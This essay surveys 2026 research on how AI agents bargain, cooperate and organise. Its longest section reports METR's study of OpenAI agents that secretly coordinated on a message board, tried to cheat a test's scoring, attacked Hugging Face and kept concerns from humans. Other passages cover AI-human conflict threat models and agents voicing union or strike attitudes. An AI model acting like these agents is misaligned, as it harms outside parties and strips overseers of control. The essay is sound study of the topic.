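Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents on real goods. In December 2025, AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees in an online marketplace, without consulting them during the negotiations. In two of the four versions of the market, each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. A broken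 folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

People whose agents ran on Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. This kind of inequality may therefore cause little open conflict, at least when people with weaker agents can't easily see what a stronger agent would have got them. But both models came from the same developer, and Liang and Xu's results suggest that the advantage might not carry over to a rival developer's model.

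Agents can also fail to reach a deal when both would gain. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had the same LLM agents trade under different rules. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade in a call market, where a central program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. They achieved only 56.4% in one-to-one bargaining, where each buyer was randomly paired with a seller, both named one price, and the pair traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

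Random pairing explains part of the loss. Given the values Chupilkin assigned to the agents, even perfect bargaining within each pair would have achieved only about 84% of the possible gains. But on average, about 3.25 pairs per round could have gained by trading, and only 1.91 did. The agents could not make a second offer, which probably explains much of the contrast with Liang and Xu's near-universal agreement.

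### Why growing strength breaks deals

In all these experiments, negotiations ended once the sides agreed or gave up, and neither side grew stronger afterwards. The experiments therefore didn't test whether an agreement between AI systems could survive upgrades, which a lasting one would have to do.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of five periods. Each has a 50% chance of winning a fight in the first period, but A's chance rises to 90% from the second period on. A fight lowers each side's total payoff by 0.25, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and every later one.

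Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.25, or 2.25, to each side. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first period. After that, A could expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.25, or 3.35, from a fight over the remaining 4. A won't accept less than that, so B can get at most 0.65 over the last four periods. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.65 to B, which is less than 2.25, so B fights now.

Both sides would prefer an even split, which would give them 2.5 each, so A has good reason to promise one. But after its upgrade, A would get only 2 from keeping the promise and 3.35 from fighting, and B can foresee this.

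Goldstein uses this kind of power shift to argue that war between AI and humanity is fairly likely. He expects AI systems to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power, with some abilities appearing suddenly. AI systems might also speed up this growth by improving themselves. People would then have a reason to attack while they still could, much as Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. An AI system that expected to fall behind another would have the same reason to attack.

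The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points each period, so that it still reaches 90% in the fifth. In the second period, B could expect 1.35 from fighting. If A gives B the whole prize now and only 1.35 after that, B gets 2.35, which is more than it would get by fighting now. A can also make acceptable offers in every later period. Goldstein cites a similar argument by Fearon that rational rivals may be able to keep bargaining while power shifts gradually, so sudden shifts are more dangerous.

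AI systems improve in sudden steps when new models are released. Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model in December 2025, and by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 was competing in the vending test. An AI system that signed a two-year agreement might therefore face a much stronger partner within months, and that partner might be a different model from the one that made the promise.

But rival developers release new models too, and B has less reason to fight if it expects an upgrade of its own. It's also unclear how much a new model changes the odds in a cyberattack or a price war. A model can do better on many tests without becoming much more likely to win a fight, especially if both sides depend on the same computers and the same owners' money.

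Some agreements themselves shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are agreements on whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people can switch them off. Two AI systems dividing computing power would face a similar problem, because the one that received more could use it to train a stronger successor.

Trade can make peace easier to keep. In the five-period example, suppose trade makes the prize 12% larger in each peaceful period and a fight ends this gain. A could then give B 1.12 in the first period and 1.13 over the remaining four, for a total of 2.25, which is what B expects from fighting. With a slightly larger gain from trade, both sides would strictly prefer peace. Linked supply chains could therefore prevent a fight even between systems that don't trust each other, as long as the stronger side can't easily replace its partner.

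### Rival ideas of a fair split

Two AI systems might both want to be fair and still disagree about what fairness means. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to Nash's, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose A and B can share 10 units of computing time, and neither gets any without a deal. A can use all 10, but B has work for only 5. The Nash solution gives each 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of its maximum, so A gets about 6.7 and B gets about 3.3. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B insists on its Nash share, their demands exceed the available time by about 1.7 units.

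Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), an AI researcher, imagines a similar dispute in *The Commitment Races problem*. Two AI systems rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lead to all-out war.

B could respond less drastically by refusing A's demand only some of the time. If B accepts a demand for 6.7 units with a probability just below 75%, A gets slightly less than 5 units on average. A then does better by asking for 5, and if A demands 6.7 anyway, the two still reach a deal almost three times in four. This works only if A knows B's policy and B can stick to it.

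### Races to commit first

Even systems that agree about fairness may gain by committing to an unfair demand. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

Bargaining can work the same way. In the earlier example, A and B could earn 100 together, while alone A could earn 40 and B could earn 10. If A commits first to taking 89, B does better to accept 11 than to earn 10 alone. If B commits first to taking 59, A does better to accept 41 than to earn 40 alone, so a weaker system that moves first can get more than a stronger one that waits. But if both make these commitments before seeing the other's, their demands add up to 148, more than the 100 available, and the deal fails.

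Kokotajlo argues that this creates pressure to commit before thinking carefully. Both systems would benefit from learning more, but each risks letting the other commit in the meantime. He thinks the problem could be worse for AI systems than for people, because an AI system might bind itself just by changing its own code. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

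A commitment also has little effect unless the other side believes it. If one AI system can't verify what another will do, it may mistake a real commitment not to back down for a bluff. Better verification would help AI systems keep fair agreements, but it would also make tough demands more effective.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, argued that a superintelligence could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small conflict between demands from becoming a disaster.

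Another proposal is a waiting period during which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. This could prevent some accidental clashes, but both sides would have to accept the waiting period before either made a binding demand.

### Making failed bargains less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) says such changes can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the sides to agree on what is fair.

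For example, A and B might replace a fight with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning. In the five-period example, this would save each side 0.25. But the loser of the lottery, unlike the loser of a fight, can still fight later. If A lost now, it could ignore the result after its upgrade and expect 3.35 from fighting. The lottery would help only if A had to honour the result.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested a different version. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent gives up a market. Bob can give the agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the adverts would have cost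 Bob $300 and his agent refuses 30% of such threats, his expected loss from the adverts falls from $90 to zero.

Telling older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to adopt this goal worked poorly across 101 scenarios. Using three separate prompts worked better. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version. This made its responses to the two kinds of threat much more alike and changed its other behaviour very little.

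But Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really has the surrogate goal. Even if she does, she has no particular reason to choose the harmless threat, because both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that a more complicated threat, such as one involving a third agent, may have no obvious harmless equivalent. And the method only limits the damage when threats fail, so Alice can still use them to get what she wants.

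Some other safe Pareto improvements require more access to the other side. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers agents that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings, which real AI systems may be unable to do reliably. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check only afterwards, and find that determining whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings. DiGiovanni adds that AI systems or the people directing them might rule out such improvements by making incompatible commitments first.

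### Enforcing deals and slowing growth

A third party could make A keep its promise of an even split. After the upgrade, A would get 1.35 more by fighting than by keeping the promise, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 1.35 would make fighting the worse choice. A could deposit this amount in advance with an enforcer that would return it only if A didn't fight.

For AI agents that work for companies, courts could play this role by fining the owners. In a conflict between the most powerful AI systems, the enforcer would have to remain strong enough to withhold the deposit after A's upgrade, and refuse to help A in return for a share of the prize. If the enforcer were another AI system, B would need to trust two systems instead of one.

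As another remedy, Goldstein suggests capping how fast AI capabilities improve and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems. In the five-period example, a cap that kept A's chance of winning at 75% would be just enough. A could then offer B the whole prize in the first period and 1.25 over the remaining four, which matches what B would get from fighting now. A would also benefit from the cap, because it would get 2.75 instead of the 2.25 it would get from fighting now.

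The cap would have to be credible, since A would gain by secretly exceeding it. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a developer could train a stronger model without releasing it. Spreading the same improvement over more periods might be easier to agree on, because A would still eventually reach 90%. But for either approach, somebody has to control A's training, and B usually can't. The developers could, if they were willing to slow their own products while their rivals did the same.

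## How OpenAI's agents organised themselves in July 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from small experiments designed to see how agents would deal with one another. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents organised itself without being asked to. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to communicate, tried to cheat on a test and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

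The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and records.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work on a task alone. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

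An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Their tasks differed, but a general method of cheating would help them all, so they had much less reason for conflict than two agents dividing a prize.

### How a coordinator emerged

The board began when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first agent doesn't seem to have planned this, and apparently thought the others had discovered messaging on their own.

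About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It had a much larger budget, so it could do much more work before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes and decided that PHASEONE[big] could take over the research.

PHASEONE[big] thought that too many agents were duplicating one another's work, and that it should delegate instead of trying to take responsibility for everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. METR estimates that its share of all assignments peaked at about 20% on 9 July, fell to about 5% by 11 July and was about 10% across its active periods.

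Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on, so its influence extended beyond the agents it messaged. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment traceable to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

Agents used the board more often to share information or ask questions than to give orders. In METR's rough classification, about 37,400 messages shared information or ideas, about 19,300 contained questions or requests, and about 3,800 dealt with coordination, such as assignments, plans and vetoes.

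### How the attack drew agents in

Early on 11 July, one agent made a breakthrough against Hugging Face and another confirmed it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR based the higher figure on the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and some of them may have taken part only briefly.

That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 made a second breakthrough and quickly became an important coordinator. JAN183411 and several other agents, including one called LILY, assigned agents to specialised "lanes". PHASEONE[big] also sent some assignments, but it didn't lead the attack. METR describes no vote or appointment. The agents that became prominent had a large budget or a recent success, and nothing in METR's account shows that they were more capable than the rest.

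The coordinators' orders explain only part of the rush to join. METR had AI agents list the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the test's scoring system | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
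| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. But if they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help with their own tasks. A visible success could have persuaded them without anyone telling them to join.

### Owners, vetoes and signatures

The agents developed rules to avoid spoiling one another's work. An agent could "own" a shared file or project, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. When the file disappeared and B didn't reply, agent D considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It followed a precedent that another agent had set, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

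Other agents followed the rules in name only. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had changed its work despite its request to hold off, and suspected a "reckless or malign" agent.

Some conventions spread because agents copied what they saw. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently independently, created its own because the main board had become too crowded. This mailbox received messages, and agents elsewhere on the board later adopted the practice.

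By 13 July, impersonation had become a problem, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Agents responded by adding digital signatures to important messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

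Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task. PHASEONE[big] often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. METR thinks that the group learned things this way that no single agent could have learned, because an agent that ended its run couldn't use the results.

Many volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have. Recruiters used this belief to pressure them. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in an experiment but tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save "hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A had a "gut" feeling that it shouldn't throw away its remaining budget, but it appears to have agreed.

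An example shows why the belief mattered. Suppose an experiment would end an agent's run but has a 10% chance of letting 100 other agents pass. If the agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing its own task, volunteering makes sense if it values each other agent's success at more than 1/500 of its own. If it thinks it has a 50% chance, that threshold rises to 1/20.

So some of these "sacrifices" needed very little concern for others. An agent that was certain to fail gave up nothing, so its action wouldn't count as cooperation in the strict sense. The case of EARLY[big] is stronger evidence, because it still had a very large budget and worried about losing its own chance. The other agents urged it to go ahead, and it eventually decided that the sacrifice was rational. METR couldn't determine how the experiment went.

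Discoveries on the board were open to everyone, so agents also had a reason to leave the work to others, as in the earlier example of 100 agents paying for research. METR noticed no free-riding of this kind, although agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a few did only that kind of work. One agent proposed a type of risky experiment that others tried, then cancelled its own version because running it might make the agent fail its task. Agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

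### Refusals

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR found that such doubts rarely changed the agents' behaviour. One agent reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, so it should continue.

There were a few exceptions. One agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept investigating but avoided actions that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for consent to email an outside researcher and request access to data. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent dropped it. METR thinks the agent that vetoed it probably took part in the attack.

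No agent alerted a person, and METR's search found only three to six cases in which one considered it. Some agents instead reported their concerns to the board, as if it were the proper authority. The group's rules could therefore restrain a member, but they also gave agents an alternative to reporting to the people running the test.

### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. METR's analysis identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning.

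Activity on the attack then fell sharply. Many followers stopped at the same time as the leaders, and the attack hadn't produced the information they wanted, so the drop doesn't show that the group depended on its leaders. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then a new coordinator, CDA23, was directing other work and had helped introduce the signatures. More agents found the board after 13 July and began signing their messages too, so at least one of the group's practices continued after many of its members had gone.

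### Why the case may not generalise

About 95% of the agents were instances of one OpenAI research model that the company didn't intend to release. The rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar models with similar tasks. Agents from rival developers might find it harder to understand each other, and those working for rival owners would also have conflicting interests. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and METR studied only agents that had found the board.

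METR's method is another reason for caution. The records were so long that METR relied mostly on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well coordinated the studied agents were. It ran a search specifically for team structures but had little time to read the results. It also couldn't run the main model to see whether the behaviour would recur.

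OpenAI's agents had already been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and METR notes a report that another company's agents used similar boards.

Training may help explain the agents' willingness to work together. In October 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported on interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems. He said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. This was difficult at first, because earlier models had learned to reason alone and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

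One researcher told METR that this kind of training could explain why agents accepted requests from the board. Nobody had asked the agents to organise during the test, but OpenAI had taught its models some of the habits needed to do so. The case is therefore weak evidence that capable AI systems would organise without such training.

Developers have a reason to continue this training, because groups can finish work faster. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the speed of a group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Understanding AI. A group with ten times as many agents would then work only about three to five times as fast. Doubling the size of a group would make it about 41 to 62% faster, close to the range that Imas and colleagues cite.

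In September 2026, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve a famous mathematical problem, but Brown gave the use of so many agents less than a tenth of the credit and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. It's unclear whether groups can do things that one agent never could. Researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found one task that a team completed but single agents didn't, even with plenty of time.

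### A tribe or a group agent

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026), Michael Morris, who studies how groups form shared norms, says the July agents acted as a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm respond to their neighbours, as birds do in a flock, whereas members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that keep it going. He sees all three in the agents' vetoes, risky experiments and signatures.

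The spread of mailboxes and signatures fits this description well. Morris also says the behaviour emerged spontaneously, in the same steps as in human evolution, but OpenAI's training makes that doubtful. The models had also learned from human writing, which is full of owners, vetoes and sacrifices, so they may have been imitating human organisations. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport likewise calls the explanation for such swarms "relatively mundane".

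In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for a group to be an agent in its own right. It must have a representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on those surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not.

The July group arguably met these conditions for a few days. The board held a shared record of what agents had found, much of their work served one aim, and they could act together. The shared aim is the weakest part of the case, because each agent was already trying to pass its own task. The group's goal may have been only what those separate goals had in common, except where agents gave up a real chance of passing.

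List also explains how groups can outperform their members by pooling judgments. Suppose eleven people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it will be right only 60% of the time. The July agents shared the mistaken belief that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI hadn't included one, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

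If a group of AI agents counts as an agent itself, that could affect who is responsible for the harm it causes. List points out that the law can hold a corporation liable even when no individual in it is to blame, and can take its assets. It's unclear what a court could take from a group of AI agents, though in July, at least, one known company was running them all.

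## Whether AI systems would form unions and keep common rules

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents had the same problem, an impossible task, which gave them a reason to work together for a few days. A union would need a shared complaint that lasts longer. If it grew into a government, as Goldstein imagines, it would also need rules that its members keep even when they would gain by breaking them. Researchers tested parts of both requirements in 2026, mostly by recording what agents wrote or how they voted in small games.

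### What a strike would need

A strike is an assurance game only if the agents have a reason to want it to succeed. Human workers can have one because they need wages and get tired. An AI agent's earnings normally go to its owner, and an agent that cares only about finishing its tasks gains nothing by working less. It might still benefit from better working terms, such as a larger computing budget or a task it can complete.

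Strikers also need leverage, which depends on how much it costs to replace them. Suppose a company runs agents that each do work worth $10 an hour. If one stops, the company can start a new copy, which needs two hours to catch up by reading the files. The strike costs the company $20 in lost work, so it has no reason to concede more than that.

If the fresh copies strike too, and the company needs five days to switch to another developer's model, it loses 120 hours of work from each of 100 agents. That loss comes to $120,000, or $1,200 per agent instead of $20.

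Whether replacement agents would also stop work therefore depends on why the first ones stopped. They may well stop too if the cause is in the model's weights or in conditions that every new copy will face. But if the grievance came from what one agent went through during a long session, a fresh copy will start work without it.

### The overworked agents

Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes a study of whether working conditions change what agents say about work. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, led the study, and his co-authors were Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen. They ran 3,680 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. They tested every combination of four conditions.

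| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of revision with no useful explanation |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Threat | None, or a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

Afterwards, each agent answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7. Only the repeated revisions changed the answers much. Agents that had gone through them expressed less faith in the system they worked under, by about 2 to 5% of the scale, or at most a third of a point. Among the questions about the system's legitimacy, agreement that society needs radical restructuring changed the most.

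The shift was small, but the agents' answers usually varied little, so for Sonnet the shift came to 0.6 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average overworked Sonnet agent would have rated the system lower than about 73% of those with easy work did.

Of the three models, only Sonnet became more supportive of unions. It also became more favourable to redistribution and more inclined to say that AI companies should treat their models fairly.

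Pay and the threat of replacement had surprisingly little effect. The agents reacted more to pointless revisions, which suggests that their answers didn't come from a strong interest in pay or survival. However, a single warning in a short session is a weak test of that.

The researchers also asked the agents to write tweets and opinion pieces. "Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words that most distinguished the overworked agents from the rest. Futurism quotes a Claude agent as writing, "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is," and a Gemini agent as calling for collective bargaining rights. But Gemini's average support for unions didn't noticeably rise in the survey, so a single quotation may not represent a model's usual answers.

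### Notes for later copies

A company can normally get rid of such attitudes by starting a new session. Hall and his colleagues ran 320 more sessions to test whether the attitudes could carry over to a new one. They asked agents to write a note for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting, then gave the notes to new agents with easy work. The new agents whose notes came from overworked agents still expressed less faith in the system, on average.

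The notes were rarely political, but they almost always discussed working conditions. One by Gemini 3 Pro was closer to advice on coping with a bad job than a call to strike. In it, the model advised the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and look for a way to appeal, and to "simply execute the task as given" if there was none.

Futurism reported that the agents had used shared files to stir one another up. But the researchers had asked for the notes that Free Systems describes, and later agents read them, so the notes aren't evidence that the agents began organising on their own.

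Companies have good reason to let agents keep notes, because the notes help new copies do the job. A company could delete any notes that contain complaints, but it might lose useful knowledge with them. If a new copy needed two hours to catch up with its predecessor's notes and ten hours without them, deleting the notes would cost the company in the earlier example $80 per agent. The company could also edit the notes, but somebody would have to read them first.

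### Whether the complaints were more than imitation

One objection is that the models were repeating writing about mistreated workers from their training data. The Wire says that such systems simulate language patterns from their data and don't become Marxist in any meaningful sense. The American Minvra's *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist* (2026) criticizes the story for misleadingly treating the agents as human and making Marx's theory of class struggle look confirmed.

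Hall and his colleagues accept much of this. They say the agents were role-playing in a sense, and they don't claim that the agents are conscious. But they argue that a role can still have practical effects. An agent that adopts the persona of a resentful worker might decide insurance claims differently or put less effort into its tasks. Some agents also showed signs of recognizing that they were in a study, which makes it harder to say how agents would behave in a real job.

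A strike that began as role-play would still stop the work. Training on similar text might even help agents from different developers coordinate, because they would all have learned what a strike is and how one usually goes. But the role would have to change what agents do, and the study measured only what they wrote. The researchers left tests of shirking and sabotage for later work.

What AI agents do may not match what they say. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), LLM agents had to decide how much to contribute to avoid a loss for the whole group. When asked, several models ranked the choices correctly and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount.

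An AI system's explicit promises may be better evidence of how it will act than its opinions are. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested six models in groups. Alibaba's Qwen contributed nothing when its group had no manager and couldn't communicate. When it could communicate, it made 143 explicit promises and broke 19 of them (13.3%). That was by far the worst record of the six, but Qwen still kept most of its promises, so a model's pledge to join a strike might be some evidence that it would.

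Agents from different developers may also differ in how readily they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 LLMs from seven developers across 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models behaved much more alike in coordination games. So a mixed group might manage a strike that each member wants to join if the others do, but struggle with one that also benefits agents that keep working.

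A strike could be much less likely to succeed if some members run on less cooperative models. Take the earlier strike that needs six of ten agents, and suppose each agent joins independently at its model's cooperation rate. Ten agents like Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about 87% of the time, while five like Opus and five like GPT-5 Nano would succeed less than 2% of the time. The cooperation rates are averages over many different games, so the real figures for a strike could be quite different.

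### Loyalty to a model family

Agents might also stick together because they see one another as the same kind of thing. Kundu and colleagues found that models that read other models' reasoning rated those models as highly similar to themselves. That could help a union recruit agents from different developers, although names can also divide the same agents.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into one group. In one game, the group had to elect a representative. Every agent voted each round and sent a message to two others, and a candidate needed three quarters of the votes to win. In another game, the agents had to agree on which members to remove. No agent gained anything by favouring its own model family.

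Factions appeared in all 24 sets of games where the prompts gave each agent a family label, and in none of the 12 sets where the prompts didn't mention families. In the games where the agents only had to agree, true labels lowered the average success rate from 96% to 81% and made the groups take 30% more rounds. The table gives the share of games that succeeded with 12 agents.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Shuffled labels |
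|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a representative | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Agree on members to remove | 82.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Elect an agent to answer a science question | 72.2% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

With shuffled labels, the agents formed factions around the families they had been told they belonged to, not their real ones. One agent, which was running on Qwen, wrote, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." The models had little information about their family apart from the label. When asked which family they belonged to, they named the right one in only 35% of answers, and when the prompt gave a false family, they repeated it in 78%. Agents also formed factions when they were given arbitrary colour names.

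This loyalty could lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. On one science question, a Qwen agent with the right answer voted for another Qwen agent with the wrong one. A round later, the first agent had switched to the wrong answer, which the group eventually submitted.

A shared name might therefore lead agents to unite even if they had no real interest in common. But a union of several families would have to overcome the divisions that such names create. Whoever writes the prompts chooses the names, so a company that feared a union could hide them, or divide its agents by calling half of them teal and the other half coral. The experiment used fairly small models with publicly available weights, so we can't tell from it whether the most capable models would be as easy to divide.

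### Loyalty that costs something

Agents gave up nothing by favouring a family in those games, whereas joining a strike usually means giving something up. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how much that matters. She put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and asked each to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. When it knew only the group names, GPT-4.1 mini gave its own group about 6.2 points more than the other. When it could keep points for itself, the gap fell to 1.8. Eleven other OpenAI models that had strongly favoured their own group also did so much less when giving points away meant keeping fewer for themselves.

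Seeing how others had behaved had a larger effect on the agents. When giving was costly, ten rounds of shared history increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Most models extended this favouritism to strangers with the same group name.

Chen then replaced the real histories with ones she had written. If the history showed groups treating both sides equally, favouritism almost disappeared. If it showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent did the same. The agents therefore seem to have been copying behaviour rather than acting out of attachment to their group. An individual's record could also outweigh group membership. When an agent had to choose between a stingy member of its own group and a generous outsider, 11 of the 15 models favoured the outsider.

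GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided points almost equally even after ten real rounds. But Astra took sides strongly when it read a history in which others had done so. Newer models may therefore be slower to start factions but still susceptible to them.

A union would therefore need some agents to make sacrifices for one another before others had any solidarity to copy. New members might follow their example once there was a record of it, but a company could prevent that by keeping the record from them, just as it could delete the overworked agents' notes.

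Chen also found that agents didn't leave for a richer group on their own, even when moving was free, but many running on weaker models left when the richer group invited them. An employer might therefore break a union more easily by approaching its members than by waiting for better terms to attract them. After a group mistreated one of its members, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or compensation, so a union that disciplined its members openly might be better at keeping them.

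### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a chance to govern themselves. Five agents fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish a round. If an agent catches too few, it draws on its savings, and it starves if they run out. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. A lake with room for 100 can therefore supply 50 a round indefinitely, more than the 35 that five agents need.

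The agents can write laws as short computer programs that cap catches, impose fines, move savings or expel a member. Software first tests each law and shows the agents its immediate effects. They then vote, and any law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

Rehm tested eight models from four developers, with five runs for each model in each version of the game. A run succeeded if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Expelled members didn't count as starved, so a group could shrink and still succeed.

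| Lake | Catch it could sustain at the end | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

With laws, 9 more groups out of 40 succeeded in the abundant lake, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. If laws had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3.5% of the time. Correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made raises that figure to 21%. The result is promising but far from certain, and the benefit disappeared when the lake couldn't feed everyone.

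### Why the laws failed under scarcity

In the smallest lake, a catch of 28 is exactly enough for four agents, so expelling one early could have saved the rest. The agents often proposed expulsions but almost never passed them. Across all three lakes, proposals that openly named an agent to expel passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% for catch limits. Of the 118 such expulsion proposals in the smallest lake, 91 would have expelled at least two agents, more than the lake required, often including the proposer. Only one of the 91 passed. It expelled four agents, three of whom voted for it.

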